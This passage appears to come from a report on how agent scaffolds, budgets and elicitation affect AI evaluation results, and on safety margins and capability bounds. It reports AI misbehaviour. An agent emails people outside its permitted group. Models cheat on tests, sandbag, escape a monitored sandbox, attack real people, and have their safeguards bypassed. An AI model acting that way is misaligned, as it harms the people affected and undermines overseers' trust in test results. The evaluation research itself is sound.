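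Instructions mattered far more in a simulation of a small business. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) gave an agent the job of emailing quarterly updates for a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff. One version of the agent's system prompt restricted the emails to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. The only guidance in the other version was that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". Only 14 of the 415 contact records in the database met all three conditions.

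A simulated manager then complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people, but never gave permission to contact anyone else. With the precise prompt, the agent emailed people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs. With the vague prompt, it did so in 13 of 15, and in one run it reached 220 people. The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the precise prompt, but that figure comes from a milder version with three complaints. The difference between 4 and 13 runs under the same conditions is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

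The firm's records also influenced which rule the agent broke. In one version of the database, the agent dropped the requirement that recipients be professional investors but kept the consent requirement. In another, where very few clients had given consent, it dropped the consent requirement in all 15 runs. The model and the task were the same, so the same agent could lead two firms with different records to break different laws.

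This evidence comes from one invented firm and mainly one model. Voroshilov designed the scenario, judged the breaches alone and has a commercial interest in advising companies on AI governance. The vague prompt also left out the rules altogether, so the result is closer to the effect of information in the scientific tasks than to the effect of wording. Telling an agent who may receive an email gives it information it lacks, unlike telling it to check its work. Upstream evaluators usually write complete task descriptions because they could not score the answers otherwise, but deployers often leave out details that an employee knows and hasn't written down.

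### What a result predicts about another configuration

A test result is most likely to carry over when the new configuration gives the agent the same information, tools and options, and enough time to use them. In the safety study, the ReAct loop and the critic mostly met these conditions, and their average effects were tiny. METR's comparison of working scaffolds had a similar result. If an insurer moved its agent from one capable scaffold to another and changed nothing else, the upstream capability score would be a reasonable first guess, to within perhaps 10 points. The guess could still be badly wrong for a particular model. Haiku, for example, lost 26 points between two scaffolds with identical tools.

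When the new configuration removes something the agent relied on, an evaluator may be able to predict the direction of the change, but the old result is little help in estimating its size. Most models did worse without the answer options, and breaches became more common without the rules about recipients. The effects of additions are harder to predict. The critic, the extra time and the specialist model all looked like improvements, but each made some results worse.

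Comparisons between models deserve less trust than they usually get. An insurer might choose model A over model B because A scored higher in an upstream evaluation. On GAIA, two models would have kept the same order after a switch from the general scaffold to the specialist one only slightly more than half the time. Costs carry over least reliably, since they differed by factors of 40 and 100.

A model that has demonstrated an ability with one scaffold still has that ability even if it scores worse with another. The insurer may have to search for the configuration that brings the ability out, but a fraudster could search for it too.

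None of these studies had enough runs to detect a change in a rare failure. In the safety study, two scaffolds count as equivalent if they differ by less than 2 points, which is sensible for common behaviours but can hide a large change in a rare one. If the claims agent pays the wrong person in 0.1% of cases in the upstream test, the rate could rise to almost 2.1%, about 21 times as many wrong payments, and still count as equivalent.

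## Drawing out capability with several scaffolds

An unsuitable scaffold can hide much of what a model can do, so an evaluator can try several to see which brings out the most. This is part of what evaluators call elicitation, which also includes better prompts, extra tools, further training and larger budgets. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which these techniques improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

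### The procedure

Suppose an upstream evaluator wants to know whether a new model can get round a payment limit, as the claims agent did when it split a £3,000 claim into three payments. The evaluator first has to decide what claim the test should support. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators matches three claims to different setups:

| Claim | Setup it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can do a task | The strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
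| One model does the task better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, in one scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds |
| The safeguards prevent misuse | The strongest attack that a realistic attacker could mount |

The evaluator then builds or borrows scaffolds to find out whether the model can split payments. These might include a simple loop, a commercial product that customers are likely to have, and a scaffold designed for long tasks. A single feature can make a large difference. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. The model did better when the scaffold used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long run so that important details stay in the model's context. AISI's list of techniques also includes generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of a model criticise each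 other.

Next, the evaluator should tune the prompts and settings on different tasks from the ones used for the reported score. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists using the same tasks for both as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for early experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It also recommends recording the discarded settings so that others can judge whether the model got a fair test.

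The best of several scores is partly luck, so the evaluator needs to test the winning scaffold again on separate tasks. Suppose five scaffolds each have a 50% chance of solving any task. If the evaluator runs each one on 20 tasks, the highest of the five scores will average about 63%. If the evaluator then runs the winner on new tasks, its score will average 50%.

The evaluator then raises the budget until the results level off, and reads the records of failed runs. Some failures have little to do with ability, such as when the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions or the model stops to wait for a person who isn't there. The evaluator should fix these problems and run the task again. If the model misunderstood a difficult concept, there may be no obvious fix, and the failure should stay in the score. Other cases require judgement. For example, an agent that checks every step may run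 out of budget on long tasks, but turning off the checking for only those tasks would fit the scaffold to the test.

Refusals can greatly change a result. AISI tested whether models could get out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, without alerting a monitor. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model refused in 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, counting refusals as failures would lower its success rate there to about 16%. The 45% figure is the better guide to capability, because the 16% figure also reflects how often this version refused.

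Successes need checking too, because a model may have cheated. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 after human reviewers excluded the successes that came from cheating. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers, which takes considerable skill but not the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

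Finally, the evaluator reports the best credible result, along with the scaffold, tools, budget, number of attempts and safeguards. Developers differ in how much they report. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for a leading model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several methods. The institute found no mention of any methods from the other five, including Meta and xAI.

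### Why the best score is a lower bound

Let S be the set of all scaffolds that someone might plausibly use, with their tools and budgets, and let T be the ones the evaluator tried. Write c(s) for the model's true success rate in scaffold s. Because every scaffold in T is also in S,

max{c(s) : s ∈ T} ≤ max{c(s) : s ∈ S}

The right-hand side is the model's capability on the task, and the left-hand side is the highest success rate the evaluator can have observed. If the three scaffolds in T succeed 20%, 35% and 50% of the time, the capability is at least 50%, but it could be 95%. Trying a fourth scaffold may raise the left-hand side and can never lower it, but the formula doesn't show how far it remains below the model's capability.

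So one split payment proves that the model can split payments, but no number of failures proves that it can't.

The inequality holds for true success rates, but evaluators only have measured scores. Luck or cheating can push a measured score above the model's real capability, so that the score is no longer a lower bound on it. Evaluators can protect against this by using fresh tasks and reading the records carefully.

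Even the best single scaffold may understate what a determined user could do, because the user can pick a different scaffold for each task. Suppose one scaffold solves tasks 1 to 6 of a ten-task test, and another solves tasks 4 to 9. The best single score is six, but someone with both scaffolds can solve nine. OpenAI's playbook says the ideal would be a scaffold optimised for every task and system, which is currently impractical. An evaluator who combines scaffolds should report the total number of attempts, since extra attempts raise the score even without a better scaffold.

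### How far a larger budget raises the bound

The token budget is the easiest part of the setup to vary, and it can greatly affect results. OpenAI reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens on AISI's cyber range improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tested. AISI expects further gains beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models, so even the best score in that test is only a lower bound on capability.

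AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a range called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none of them could. Small budgets cause this kind of error most often on long tasks, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take.

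Shorter tasks show the same pattern. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a collaboration with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates the possible effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would require a budget of 100 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that would require 200 million.

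A curve like this has no obvious stopping point. Irregular proposes looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If two out of ten $10 attempts succeed, the cost per success is $50. As the budget grows, this figure usually falls at first, because more runs succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a reasonable place to stop for an evaluator with limited money. It is a less reliable guide to what attackers would spend, since those who expect to steal millions can afford an inefficient search. With AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. Evaluators pay much more in total because they need many tasks and repeated runs.

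A larger token budget helps only on some tasks. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. METR's results suggest that even on software tasks, the gains may not continue at high budgets for every kind of programming. More tokens might help the claims agent add up an invoice, which it can check, but would probably help less with deciding whether a customer's story is believable.

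### Do better models need less elicitation?

There are good reasons to expect elicitation to matter less as models improve. In 2024, when evaluators used GPT-4 as a reference model, they might have had to train a model to follow instructions and use tools before testing it as an agent. Current models usually have these skills already. A strong model may also succeed with a poorly written prompt that would make a weaker one fail. METR found no clear gain from commercial scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.7 performed almost the same with the two GAIA scaffolds that had identical tools. Both results fit this view.

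AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. On its cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, measured at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so an evaluator with a small fixed budget would underestimate both how capable the models are and how quickly they are improving. Before November 2025, extra tokens rarely changed results, because models lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from mistakes.

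Both sides can be right, because elicitation includes different kinds of help. A better model needs less guidance on each step, so careful wording and reminders to plan may add little. It can also keep working productively for much longer, so the token limit and the handling of long context matter more. AISI acknowledges that it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

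Some apparent evidence that better models need less elicitation may come from easy tasks. If a model solves nearly everything in every scaffold, the scaffolds will look equally good. AISI's short cyber tasks are close to that point. Without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate time horizons. Averages also hide the roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set, on which newer models did worse than their predecessors, so an evaluator can't assume that a setup that suited the old model will suit the new one.

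### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators eliciting a capability assume that the model is trying to succeed. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which they call sandbagging. Its failure would then reveal little about what it can do.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot do something, and expects a capable model that tries to succeed in the test 90% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the model has the capability falls from 50% to

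0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

Now suppose a capable model would hold back in 30% of such tests. Its chance of succeeding falls to 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, and the probability after a failure is

0.37 / (0.37 + 1) ≈ 27%

The same failed test now leaves three times as much doubt that the model lacks the ability. A genuine success is still as strong a sign that the model has the ability, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks.

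Models often recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. But a model that recognises a test may not hold back in it. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.5 answered essentially every question correctly even when the evaluator Apollo Research gave it reasons to believe that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. In 52% of these runs, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, against none of the comparison runs. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in this test, but weaker evidence about tests where the reason to sandbag is less obvious or the stakes seem higher.

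How a model reacts seems to depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

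*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that fits this finding. A line was added to a task that invited cheating, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line told the models the purpose of the test as well as that they were being tested. This was a quick experiment in one environment. If other tests have similar effects, though, a model that rarely misbehaves in testing could misbehave much more often in use.

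Evaluators have mainly looked for recognition in the reasoning that models write down, and this is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to. This does not show that they hide their reasoning unprompted, but it does make the absence of recognition in their written reasoning less reassuring than it used to be.

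Some developers examine the model's internal states instead. Anthropic used tools that read these states and found that recognition of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how those choices changed. The objection is reasonable, because a reader can't correct a result for test recognition without knowing at least whether that recognition made the model look better or worse.

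Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence, even if the model thought the situation was simulated. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who dismissed this behaviour as a response to an obvious test would have missed a real danger.

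More realistic tests may reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, describes using real conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate a new model's release. A developer can do this for uses it already has on record, but it has no conversations from, for example, an insurer's agent that hasn't been built yet.

### What the results offer a deployer

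Elicitation can show a deployer a problem before it becomes common. If the evaluator's best scaffold gets a model to split payments at $60 a run, the same behaviour may become much cheaper as prices fall and models improve. The insurer can have its payment software enforce the limit before that happens. AISI is also interested in using elicitation for forecasting, since today's model with a strong setup may approximate a later model with an ordinary one.

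Testing with several scaffolds also makes an evaluator less likely to call a capable model harmless, which is why the European Union asks for it in its code of practice for AI developers.

Deployers also benefit from a common baseline for comparing models. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, because customers are likely to use it, rather than rely only on a bare connection to the model. An insurer comparing two models learns more if both ran in a known scaffold with the same budget. But a fair comparison and a strong capability estimate may require different tests. AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold to keep results comparable, and accepts that these limits understate what models can do. An evaluator with enough money can run both kinds of test and label them clearly.

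All of these results come from the evaluator's own tools and data, not the insurer's. Safety concerns can also force an evaluator to use weaker tools than a real attacker has. AISI had given its agents internet access to match what an attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that after the attack on real people, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened that access before resuming most of its work.

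The best score can also mislead an insurer that wants to know how well its own agent will work. If a model reads 95% of invoices correctly in the best of six scaffolds, it may read only 70% correctly in the insurer's scaffold. The 95% is a lower bound on what the model can do, but it may be far too high an estimate for the insurer's agent. The best score on a harmful task also doesn't indicate how often the agent will choose to do that task, because the evaluator deliberately pushed the model towards it.

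Finally, an evaluator may remove safeguards that the deployer is counting on. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one, and several developers test versions trained to refuse less. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do, because refusals would hide its capabilities. But an insurer that expects the model to refuse suspicious requests needs a separate test of the refusals, against someone trying hard to get past them. When AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, they found a single method that got past them on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a scaffold that applied the method automatically and kept using it after the safeguards blocked an attempt.

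## Conservative bounds and safety margins

The best score from elicitation is a lower bound on what a model can do. To rule out a harm, an evaluator needs an upper bound that the true failure rate or capability should not exceed. Engineers call such a bound conservative. It is attractive when evaluators cannot test every configuration, because one bound can cover configurations that nobody has tried. But each bound depends on assumptions that a deployer can unknowingly violate.

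### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose an upstream evaluator runs a mock claims agent on 300 claims and it never pays the wrong person. Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one claim. If the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

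p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean runs, the limit is 1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty sets of 300 runs would be free of failures.

A 1% limit on the failure rate still allows a large chance of at least one failure over many runs. Suppose the evaluator initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 clean runs, the agent therefore has a 301/601 chance, or about 50%, of handling the next 300 claims without a wrong payment.

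The method is still cheap for modest targets. An insurer that can accept one wrong payment in 1,000 needs 3,000 clean runs, which cost £300 at ten pence each. The method becomes impractical for rare, catastrophic failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) covers software on which lives depend, where targets range from one failure in ten million hours to one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that software meets the stricter target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

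In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the related point that requirements often exceed what anyone can demonstrate, even where engineers might be able to meet them. Industry has not fully resolved this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes how one part of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at the most demanding safety level, while another part acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

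Multiplying two agents' error rates gives their combined rate without a direct test, but only if the agents fail independently. If the claims agent errs on 1% of claims and a second agent independently misses 1% of those errors, the combined rate is 0.01%, for which a direct test would need 30,000 clean runs. Butler and Finelli identified independence as the key assumption behind running several separately written versions of a program, and found it problematic. Agents built on similar models tend to make similar mistakes. If the second agent misses half of the first one's errors because it would have made them too, the combined rate is 0.5%, fifty times the estimate.

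### Situations the tests never reached

The rule of three also assumes that the test claims come from the same distribution as the real ones. John Musa, a software engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the operational profile for this reason. The profile describes how often each kind of situation occurs in use. A tester who has one can draw tests in the same proportions, and the failure rate in testing then estimates the failure rate in use. An upstream evaluator has no such profile for an insurer it doesn't know about.

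Suppose a share w of the insurer's claims falls in situations that the evaluator never sampled, such as claims in a language missing from the tests. If the agent fails on a share q of those, its overall failure rate is

F = (1 − w)p + wq

The clean runs limit p to about 3/n. They provide no information about q, which could be as high as 1, so the limit on F becomes

(1 − w) × 3/n + w

With n = 300 and w = 5%, this is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. More upstream testing barely helps:

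| Clean runs | Limit if w = 0 | Limit if w = 1% | Limit if w = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.00% | 1.99% | 5.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.10% | 5.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.01% |

Further runs cannot bring the last column below 5%, because they all come from the other 95% of situations. The evaluator doesn't know w either, and a change in configuration can suddenly raise it. If 40% of customers attach photographs and the insurer connects a new service that reads them, at least 40% of claims will be of a kind that nobody has tested.

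Setting q to 1 is very pessimistic, since an agent rarely fails in every unfamiliar situation. If the evaluator assumed that it fails in at most 10% of them, the limit for 300 runs and w = 5% would drop from 6% to about 1.5%. The lower limit may well be closer to the truth, but it depends on a judgement about how similar the unfamiliar claims are to the familiar ones, and none of the 300 runs supports the figure of 10%.

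The mix of claims matters even when the tests covered every kind. Suppose 270 of the 300 test claims were routine and 30 were disputed. An insurer with the same mix can use the 1% limit. A firm that handles only disputed claims has just 30 relevant runs, so its limit is about 10%.

Repeated runs can also make the limit look lower than it is. An evaluator may reach 300 runs by running ten claims thirty times each. If the agent always fails on some claims and never on others, the repeats add no information, and ten claims without a failure leave a limit of about 26%. (The approximation 3/n is slightly too high for so few claims.) Undetected failures raise the limit further. If the grader detects only half of the wrong payments, a result with no detected failures limits the rate of detected failures to 3/n and the rate of all failures to twice that.

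### Margins in developers' safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable models bound catastrophic risks differently, by setting capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Better scaffolds and tools can make a model more capable between tests, so a careful developer sets its warning level below the dangerous level. The gap between the two is a safety margin.

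METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the European Union's code of practice, includes a threshold that shows how the arithmetic could work. A model reaches it by solving, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Suppose a developer tests every six months, the length of task that its models can handle doubles in that time, and a deployer's scaffold might double it again. The alarm then has to go off at 8/(2 × 2) = 2 hours. More generally, the alarm level is

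T / (g × e)

where T is the dangerous level, g is growth between tests and e is the improvement that someone else's configuration could add.

This bound fails if a new configuration multiplies the time horizon by more than e. Setting e = 2 would be a poor guess, because a larger token budget alone lengthened the best models' time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks about sevenfold. With e = 7, a model just below the two-hour alarm could reach 28 hours before the next test. To allow for a sevenfold gain, a developer would have to set the alarm at 34 minutes, which leading models already exceed.

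The growth factor can also be too small. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A developer that had based its margin on the earlier trend would use it up in roughly half the expected time.

Few developers publish anything precise enough for an outsider to do this calculation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. But a margin can be quantified only if the threshold is, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on stating thresholds as numbers. Many wrote of "meaningful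 uplift" without defining "meaningful".

The closest thing to a published safety margin is often the interval between tests. Naver, a South Korean technology company, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. If it relied on the second trigger alone, its alarm would need a margin of at least six just to cover growth between tests. Microsoft commits to repeating its tests at least every six months to catch gains from further training and tools. METR's template requires a lighter test before a model receives new tools and whenever its effective compute (the computing power behind it, adjusted for more efficient training) doubles. The developer can follow the rule about tools when it adds them itself, but when the insurer connects one, the developer may never find out that a test was due.

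Stelling and colleagues found that companies paid little attention to what others might add to a model. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on explaining how later improvements, including scaffolds, affect their capability assessments. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each. Anthropic's framework accounted for widely accessible improvements, which leaves out a specialist scaffold that one firm builds for itself. Ten companies scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes such as the falling cost of elicitation. No company showed convincingly that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk within the level it had chosen to accept.

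These scores measure what companies promise in public, so a company with good private practice could score badly. Some of the documents have also changed. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, describes the policy's basic design principle as flexibility and notes that Anthropic can change the contents at any time. By August, the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

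A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but each revision also changes the safety margin. Elon Musk's company xAI published specific thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version. Stelling and colleagues note that its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

Even a good safety margin only helps if the developer acts when a model crosses the warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But a developer that takes several months to recognise the crossing loses those months of preparation. On November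 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

None of these margins was meant to protect an insurer from wrong payments, so a model can stay far below every catastrophic threshold and still handle claims poorly.

### If the strongest version cannot do it

An evaluator may not need to estimate a failure rate. If the strongest system it can build on a model cannot carry out some harm, weaker systems on the same model should not be able to either. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It suits upstream evaluation because the evaluator doesn't need to know the deployer's instructions, customers or supervision.

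A conservative bound on a model's capabilities only works for harms that are hard to carry out. A model may be unable to help much with designing a biological weapon, which takes rare skill, but an agent that processes claims can pay the wrong person using only the skills it needs for its ordinary work.

One setup is clearly weaker than another if it has a smaller budget and only some of the other's tools, with no resources the other lacks. Many pairs of setups can't be ranked this way. For example, the evaluator's agent may have a better scaffold and a hundred times the budget, while the insurer's agent has a store of genuine medical letters. If the evaluator's agent fails to produce a convincing false injury claim, the insurer's agent might still succeed by copying one of the letters. The evaluator therefore has to argue separately that no plausible deployer can add a resource that would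 let the agent succeed where the evaluator's failed.

Some of the most important current safety judgements depend on arguments of this kind. Anthropic's August 2026 report argues in eight steps that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside explanation of the report, notes that Anthropic formalised this argument more than its arguments about automated research and weapons. The first step is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly as models grow.

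*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment from October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

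METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied in part on Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR based that judgment partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

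That second reason partly answers the objection about untested setups. After a release, thousands of organisations try a model in configurations that no evaluator would have thought of, and if one of them had automated a field of research, somebody would probably have heard. But this evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release the model, and it is weak for anything that people would keep secret, such as a successful attack.

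Tests are becoming less able to show what a model cannot do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on the wider trend, information from Anthropic and weaknesses such as misreading subtle instructions. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

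When a model solves the hardest tasks available, the evaluator no longer has an upper bound on its capability, even if the model still falls well short of the dangerous level. Harder tests can restore the bound for a while, but not once the model can do the harm. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can then argue that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Both arguments depend much more on the configuration. Whether safeguards work depends partly on the permissions and supervision the deployer sets up, and how often a model attempts something can change with its instructions, data and collaborators. So as models improve, upstream evaluators lose the safety argument that depended least on knowing the deployment.

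### Clearing the largest set of tools

Evaluators can bound the capabilities of a combination of tools without test runs. The bound uses the closure, which is the set of everything an agent can reach from its starting capabilities under a list of rules. Adding starting capabilities never removes anything from the closure. If a starting set A is part of a larger set B, then the closure of B contains A, and no rule can add anything to that closure. The closure of A is the smallest set with those two properties, so it lies inside the closure of B.

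It follows that if the largest set of tools a deployer may use cannot reach a forbidden outcome, no smaller selection from it can either. Suppose that, of the insurer's twenty optional tools, email, records search and messaging together allow disclosure of customers' details and the other seventeen do not affect disclosure. If the insurer rules out records search, one calculation on the remaining nineteen tools shows that none of their 524,288 possible combinations allows disclosure. An upstream evaluator could do the same for a published list of permitted tools without knowing which ones deployers will choose.

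If the insurer permits all twenty tools, the closure includes disclosure, so the insurer can't use the bound to clear any set of tools. But only one set in eight contains all three of the tools that together allow disclosure. The insurer can clear the other 917,504 of the 1,048,576 sets by running three calculations, each leaving out a different one of the three tools. Such a division is easy to find when there is one dangerous combination, but much harder when there are hundreds that overlap.

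The method is even less useful with a general shell, a tool that lets the model run any command on a computer. If that computer holds customer records and has an internet connection, the shell can read the records, fetch text from strangers and send data out. The shell alone provides all three abilities, so any set of tools that includes it could disclose the records. The same is true of most other harms that someone could cause from a computer. Coding agents usually need a shell, so the calculation would give the same answer for nearly all their configurations.

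The insurer could run the shell in a sandbox with no records and no internet access. The rules for the shell would then be much narrower, and the bound might become useful again. But the bound would depend on the model staying inside the sandbox, and Claude Mythos 5.2 often escaped AISI's weakest one.

A safe set of tools can become unsafe when a deployer removes a protective one. Suppose one of the twenty tools blocks outgoing messages that contain customer details. An evaluator might assume that this tool always runs and conclude that the full set is safe, but a deployer could leave it out, and the smaller set would allow disclosure. The guarantee that smaller sets are also safe holds only if every rule adds to what the agent can reach. A blocking tool reduces what the agent can reach, so the evaluator has to calculate the closure without it or make sure that no deployer can remove it.

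Measured behaviour does not follow the closure rule. Suppose an agent with all its tools makes a wrong payment in one claim in 1,000, and one of those tools refers doubtful claims to a handler. If the insurer removes that tool, the agent has to pay or refuse every claim. It might then make a wrong payment in one claim in 50, twenty times as often, even though it can do less than before. Removing components can also raise scores. In Liu's experiments with scaffold components, tool use alone scored higher than the full set. An evaluator who sees no failures in the largest configuration therefore cannot assume that smaller ones are safe.

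### When a bound is too loose to use

An evaluator can always make a bound safer by loosening it. The evaluator can assume failure in every untested situation, allow for a scaffold ten times better than any seen so far, or assume that a shell lets the model do anything. The bound will then hold for almost every configuration, but it will differ little between them.

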